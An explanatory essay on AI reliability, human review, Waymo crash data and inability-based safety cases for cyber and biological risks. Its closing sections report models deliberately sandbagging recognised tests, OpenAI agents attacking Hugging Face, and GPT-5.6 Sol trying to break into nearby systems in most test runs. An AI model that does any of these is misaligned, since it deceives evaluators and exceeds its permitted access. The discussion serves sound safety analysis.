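Two systems can have the same expected loss but very different worst cases. In the $500 example, every error the first system misses might cost $500. With the second, 999 out of 1,000 missed errors might cost nothing and the last might cost $500,000. The expected cost is $13.30 for both, but only the second system could bankrupt a small firm.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because a good average could conceal a rare catastrophe. Their separate safety score has a milder form of the same problem. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1, so an agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits severe violations in 1%. They also report frequency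 and severity separately, which a buyer needs to tell these agents apart. On τ-bench, the most common violations involved money, such as a wrong refund. Severe violations were rare in the best models.

Errors cost less when someone can tell in advance where they will occur. Suppose the AI in the invented example makes mistakes only on invoices in foreign currencies, which make up a tenth of the work. The firm can give those invoices to the person and use the AI unchecked for the rest, at an average cost of $4.90 per invoice. If the AI instead made errors on a random 10% of invoices, the firm would need a reviewer to check every invoice.

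An agent could also help by saying when it is unsure, but only if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong, which is called discrimination. Calibration alone is not enough, because an agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports don't help users decide which outputs to check. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a policy submission based on an earlier round of 14 models, says that agents "cannot tell when they are likely to fail". The later results support a weaker claim, that agents' confidence is not yet a dependable guide on open-ended tasks.

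### Shared errors and errors that cannot be undone

Copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, whereas different people tend to make different mistakes. At the error rates in the example, an office that handles 1,000 tasks a day would miss an average of five errors a day. If the errors are independent, it will usually miss between one and nine. If they all come from a rare change in the data that makes every copy fail in a way no reviewer notices, it might miss none for 199 days and 1,000 on the next. The average is the same in both cases, but the office needs a plan for total failure only in the second.

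Driverless taxis have had this problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that US regulators are investigating 2,895 Waymo cars. Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights, and schools in Austin recorded 19 violations. Shared software should also make such a fault easy to correct, because one update reaches every car. Waymo sent out an update in late 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after it said the update was complete. The company says it has made further improvements and received no citations after March 2026.

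A power cut can also stop many cars at once. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article on the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that Waymo taxis stalled at dark traffic lights during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them manually, and one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. A single human driver who stopped at a dark traffic light and didn't move would have caused much less trouble.

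Whether someone can undo an error may matter more than its frequency. If the firm in the $50,000 example changed its procedures so that it could reverse 99% of missed errors for $50 each, the average loss per missed error would drop to about $550. The expected cost of a task would fall from $260.80 to $13.55, without any change to the AI. Replit's decision to keep its coding agent away from live databases was a change of this kind. The saving depends on someone noticing the error in time, so it would be smaller for a mistake that stays hidden for months.

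### Whether human review works

Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work first. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant but "an unacceptable autonomous system". The invented example supports this when errors are expensive. But when a missed error loses less than $390, the unchecked AI costs less than a person who makes no errors, so a 90% success rate does not rule out unsupervised use for all jobs.

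The argument also assumes that the person is paying attention. Partly automated cars, which steer and brake but need a driver ready to take over, are a warning here. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supervising such a car is monotonous, which tires people's attention, and many drivers trust the technology too much. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body that car insurers fund.)

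Experts can over-trust machines too. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but accuracy among the most experienced still fell from about 82% to 46%.

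Those figures come from one medical task and do not transfer directly to office work, but they make a catch rate of 95% look optimistic. In the $500 example, the cost per task would be about $36 if reviewers caught 46% of errors, and about $48 if they caught 20%, which is more than the person costs. The AI is worth using only if reviewers catch at least 37% of errors.

Review may also get worse as the AI gets better, because people who rarely find an error may stop looking carefully. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 95% to 50%, twice as many errors get through. If each missed error loses $50,000, the improved AI would raise the expected cost of a task from $260.80 to $507.40.

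Reviewers can resist a wrong suggestion by working out their own answer before they see the AI's, but in the example this would take as much work as doing the task. Review saves the most work when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For instance, a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, although some lawyers don't. A second model can review answers without getting tired, but it may make the same mistakes as the first.

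A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate by adding known errors to their queue and counting how many they find. It needs to repeat the test, since their attention can fade after the first few weeks.

Waymo's cars have no driver to supervise them, but they can ask remote staff for help with unusual situations. This safeguard can also fail. Head Topics describes a January 2026 incident in which a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present.

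### Driverless taxis in limited areas

A system with known limits can still be useful if its operator uses it only where it works. Waymo's cars, for example, can do all the driving, but only in certain places and conditions. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a limited service in Austin in 2024. In Phoenix, its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024.

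The first of those miles could not have shown that the cars were safe. Human drivers in Phoenix had about 4.4 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2021, so 74,000 miles of human driving would produce only about a third of a crash on average. A company has to justify its first driverless trips with other evidence, such as simulations and supervised driving. Crash rates become useful later, when it decides whether to expand.

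Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and the company publishes their crash rates. IIHS researchers made an independent comparison for 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). They took the crash reports that US law requires from operators of automated cars and removed duplicates and events that were not really crashes on public roads. Many of the remaining 736 incidents were trivial, because for most of that period companies had to report almost any contact. The researchers read each description and judged that a reasonable person would certainly or possibly have told the police about only 22% of them.

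Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those crashes, in about 50 million miles. The table compares both sets of results with human drivers:

| Crashes per million miles | Source | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Police-reportable crashes with an injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
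| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

### Objections to the comparison

The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a car can beat this average without being "safe", and that it would be equally reasonable to compare the car with how well a person could drive. The right standard depends on the decision. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis would reduce injuries should compare them with the drivers they would replace, including the bad ones. A regulator deciding whether a particular fault is acceptable may reasonably ask what a careful driver would have done.

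Critics also say the comparison mainly shows the benefit of new cars with automatic braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Insurance data suggest that the age of the cars explains little of the difference. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of 2018 to 2021 models. Waymo has an interest in that result, and newer models may have better safety features.

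The choice of roads has a larger effect. Both comparisons leave out freeways, but nearly half of the Waymo crashes that IIHS counted were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and risky. For IIHS, Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes by either method, 90% fewer by Waymo's and 76% fewer by IIHS's, but the fivefold difference between the human benchmarks makes any exact percentage doubtful.

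Empty cars also lower the injury rate. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody in it, and these were less likely to injure anyone. The airbag figures show a similarly large difference, and they are a useful check because Waymo says its airbags open whether or not the car has passengers.

Neither study yet provides much evidence about deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, but a fleet no safer than people would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result and does not report deaths separately.

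According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, said that overall safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The incidents with school buses and the blackout partly support his point, since a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate. But the crash reports are public, and an independent group reached broadly the same conclusion as Waymo. Outsiders can't check the crash rates of Waymo's competitors in the same way, because those companies don't publish how far their driverless cars travel.

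The results also apply only to the conditions the cars drove in. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after cars entered active construction zones. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the company then stopped freeway service across the United States and issued two recalls, though it reported no collisions or injuries in closed freeway lanes. The freeway problem was no reason to take the cars off city streets, where their crash rate was low, but that low rate was no evidence that they could handle freeway roadworks.

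### The costs of waiting and of going ahead

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the US Governors Highway Safety Association, criticises people for expecting driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause (*New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, by GHSA). Delaying the use of driverless cars also harms people, although nobody can identify which people. By the IIHS injury figures, shifting 100 million miles of driving from humans to cars like Waymo's would mean about 121 fewer injury crashes.

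Suppose a city could replace that many miles every year, starting now, or wait a year for cars with half the current cars' injury rate. The better cars would prevent another 14 injury crashes a year, so it would take almost nine years to make up for the 121 crashes that the current cars would have prevented during the delay. Waymo cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which similarly found that introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Companies can also keep improving cars that are already on the road, which strengthens the case for starting early.

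The calculation assumes that the cars replace human driving. If cheap taxis lead people to travel more, some of the benefit disappears. By these figures, more than five driverless miles would have to replace each mile of human driving before injury crashes increased.

A stronger reason to wait is that an early disaster can delay the technology for longer than caution would have. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a driverless car from General Motors' Cruise dragged a woman whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes. Models that compare only injury rates omit this risk of delay. They also treat the injury rate as known, although it is least certain when a company has driven the fewest miles.

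Waiting also makes sense when a short delay would produce useful evidence and a mistake would be hard to reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that safety is a main reason organisations are slow to adopt AI where errors are dangerous. But caution has a downside too, because understating a system's abilities can lead people to reject a useful one, just as hype can lead them to adopt a bad one.

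For the firm in the invented example, a trial would cost only $2,100 extra. Its staff could keep doing the work while the AI did the same 300 tasks and reviewers checked the results. If the AI's error rate were 10%, the trial would measure it to within about three and a half percentage points. Reviewers would probably miss only one or two errors, too few to estimate well how often they miss them, so the firm would also need to plant some errors for them to find. With 10,000 tasks a year, waiting a full year to use the AI would cost the firm about $267,000 in lost savings if each missed error cost $500. If each missed error cost $50,000, using the AI for that year would cost about $2.2 million more than keeping the error-free person.

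## When release depends on what a model cannot do

A developer has to judge before release whether its new model would help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. It can't learn this from a trial, as a firm can learn how often an AI makes bookkeeping errors. Many developers have relied on an inability argument, a case for releasing a model because it lacks the skill to cause a given harm.

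Misjudging a dangerous skill has very different costs from misjudging a useful one:

| | Useful skill, such as bookkeeping | Dangerous skill, such as breaking into networks |
|---|---|---|
| People overrate the model | They get poor work | The developer restricts the model too much and blocks some legitimate uses |
| People underrate the model | They miss out on a useful tool | The developer releases a model that can do serious harm |

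Making release depend on what a model cannot do reverses the burden of proof. Someone selling bookkeeping software has to show that it works, and customers can wait until the evidence is good enough. When a skill is dangerous, the developer has to show that the model lacks it, and a lack of evidence counts against release. This is harder to show because the claim has to hold for every setup.

A developer that wants a high score on a coding benchmark will look for the best prompts and harness, but it has less incentive to do so when testing for a dangerous skill, because a low score is more convenient. Goemans and colleagues, whose work on cyber risk is described below, warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly.

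### The steps of an inability argument

An inability argument is a kind of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in particular conditions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI. Their inability argument has to hold even if the developer publishes the model and removes every restriction. In outline, the developer has to:

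1. Name the harm and have a red team list the ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause it.
2. Choose proxy tasks, which are safe to run and easy enough that a model that fails them could not carry out the red team's plans.
3. Test the model on those tasks with strong elicitation, including further training on examples of people doing them.
4. Show a margin of safety, for instance by finding that the model also fails much easier versions of the tasks.
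5. Show that the model will still lack the skill after users have modified it or built better software around it.

The margin in step 4 covers improvements that the red team did not think of. GPT-2 had a very large margin because it was so weak. A model that fails only the last part of a simulated attack has almost no margin, since a better harness might be enough for it to complete the attack.

An argument with many steps can be much less certain than any single step. Suppose the argument depends on six independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each. The chance that all six are true is 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 74%. If even one is false, the argument no longer shows that the model is safe, although the model may still be safe.

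Clymer and colleagues consider inability arguments practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working as models improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous skills. Developers would then need to argue either that safeguards prevent the harm (a control argument) or that the model would not cause the harm even if it could (a trustworthiness argument).

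### A worked example from cyber security

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to cyberattacks. It divides the general claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into claims about particular attackers, methods and targets. One is that the model would not enable a technically minded non-expert to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.

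The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. A non-expert using the model must not do as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. To set that threshold, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only a search engine, ideally from experiments with people. Such experiments are expensive, and paid volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

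Nobody can write tests for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch for new attacks after release and take the model offline if necessary. They acknowledge that harm could occur before developers respond, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded copies of it.

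Under the template, developers also test the easiest dangerous attacks first, assuming that a model that fails at those is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. This assumption is doubtful because language models' abilities are so uneven. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) sketch a similar argument for several kinds of risk, but say that an argument of this form might not be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

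### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Good evidence about biological risk is especially scarce, because few studies observe people doing physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest randomised trial. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that is not known to cause disease.

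Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, which means only that chance could plausibly have produced either difference. For the core tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with models runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.62 times that rate. Given the internet group's rate of 6.6%, that is a range of about 2% to 17%.

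The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, an effect that a government would very much want to know about.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been with more successes.

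Whether this is reassuring depends on how large a gain would be cause for concern. The interval lies below a threefold gain on a typical task, but the trial does not rule out a gain above 1.5-fold. It therefore supports the claim that mid-2025 models did not make novices dramatically better at typical laboratory tasks, but not the claim that they gave no help.

Partial progress also suggests some benefit. The share of people who reached a given stage was higher in the group with models for 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Anyone who reached a late stage had also passed the earlier ones, so these 21 results are not independent evidence. The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video is better at showing how to handle cells.

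Models help novices more with questions on a screen than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds. The laboratory study used different tasks, so comparing the two does not show exactly how much of the benefit disappears in a laboratory.

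The laboratory result may not apply to newer models or more skilled users. Participants mainly had models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Four in ten participants with model access never uploaded a photograph of their work. But the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials, so a real project would be harder. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

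### How a claim of inability expires

Claims about what models cannot do in cyber security have gone out of date within weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

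It did not finish Cooling Tower, a second simulation that involves industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure was not good evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. A month later, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

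The rise from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result matters more for an inability argument, because a single success refutes a claim that no model can do a task.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some people judged Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 because they relied on tests of an early version. The version Anthropic gave to selected outside organisations was much stronger. A safety case therefore has to name the version evaluators tested, and the developer has to repeat the tests on the version it releases.

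Test results also depend on how much computing the model is allowed to use. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each simulated attack, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. To measure progress over time, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, which it says understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest tasks under that limit, but solved it every time without the limit. A low limit makes it easier to compare models over time, but the results are a poor basis for a release decision because an attacker can pay for more tokens.

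The simulations also make attacks easier in some ways. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. A developer that wanted to argue that the model cannot attack well-defended networks would need tests with active defenders.

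A margin of safety can shrink quickly when progress speeds up. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Suppose a dangerous task takes an expert 16 hours and the best model can handle 4-hour tasks. A successor would need two doublings to reach the dangerous level, which would take 16 months at the November rate but just over nine at the February rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

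### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra shows what happens when an inability argument fails. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous abilities, a model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

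On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had not yet concluded that the model was this dangerous, but under the reversed burden of proof it had enough reason to act because it could no longer argue that the model wasn't.

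On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the threshold, seven months after the company released its first model treated as High, the level below. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen those flaws during training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. While working on that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it built working attacks against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

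OpenAI released the model two days later. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's protections as significantly stronger. The case for release had become a control argument. In tests that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals and attempts are independent, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once.

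That is not an estimate of successful misuse, because OpenAI also uses separate filters, monitors accounts and restricts access to the most advanced abilities. But it does show that a high refusal rate is weaker protection than a model's inability to do the task. OpenAI expects the extra safeguards to sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including the work of people defending computer systems.

### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

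Anthropic still uses an inability argument for new types of chemical and biological weapons, but no longer for known types. A model reaches the company's lower threshold, CB-1, if it would significantly help people with only basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon of a known type. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but judges that it has not reached CB-2.

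For known weapons, Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards such as automatic filters, while for new ones it relies partly on the model's inability to help. It also gave Opus 5.5 broader safeguards in case it has misjudged what the model can do, but these limit some biology research and make the model less useful to legitimate biologists.

A judgment that a model has not reached a threshold is harder to support than OpenAI's finding about Astra. OpenAI could point to working attacks, but nobody can safely ask a model to develop a new weapon to test whether it can. The judgment has also become less certain. In June, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's system card (a safety report) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, called its conclusion about CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

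The outcome also depends on how the company words the threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording sounds more demanding, so verdicts based on different versions of the definition may not be comparable.

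*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is an outside assessment of a model that Anthropic announced in September. The reviewers agree that the model probably does not reach CB-2, but they find the evidence thin. It depended heavily on the judgment of a small group of experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources in one automated test, so a larger budget might have raised the model's score. Anthropic also reported no independent check of its conclusion about CB risk, although it had let outsiders examine the model for other risks.

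Judgments about smaller models depend on those about larger ones. Because stronger models had not reached CB-2, Anthropic concluded that Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, had not either. It ran only automated tests on Haiku for these risks, without the experts and other participants it uses for its leading models. This saves a lot of work, but if the judgment about the larger models is wrong, the judgment about Haiku loses most of its support. A smaller model can also be better than larger ones at one part of a task. On one test, Haiku predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did, though it had trouble using the predictions to design new sequences.

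### Models that recognise a test

A failed test is evidence of inability only if the model was trying. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it thought it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently without any intent to deceive, for example by refusing a request that looks like a trap. A more worrying possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can.

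Suppose a model would succeed at a dangerous task 20% of the time if it tried, but recognises 95% of trials as tests and fails those on purpose. Evaluators would measure a success rate of 1%. If the model recognised every trial, they would measure zero however many they ran. When evaluators calculate how much a run of failures proves, they usually assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

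In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to sandbag. Models have improved so much since then that developers cannot rely on that judgment. Further training on correct solutions offers some protection, because it pushes the model towards succeeding whether or not it was sandbagging before. But Clymer and colleagues caution that researchers do not understand well when this works. The examples may show a method that suits people but not the model, and a very advanced model might be able to resist the training.

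Evaluators can also compare a model's score with those of earlier and smaller models in the same family. An unexpectedly low score on one dangerous skill would be a reason to investigate.

Tests of how a model chooses to behave have the same problem. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test in which a model could break into nearby systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Sol's attempts are a warning even if the model recognised the test, but Astra's result is reassuring only if Astra would behave the same way when it did not think it was being tested. OpenAI therefore also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in ordinary use.
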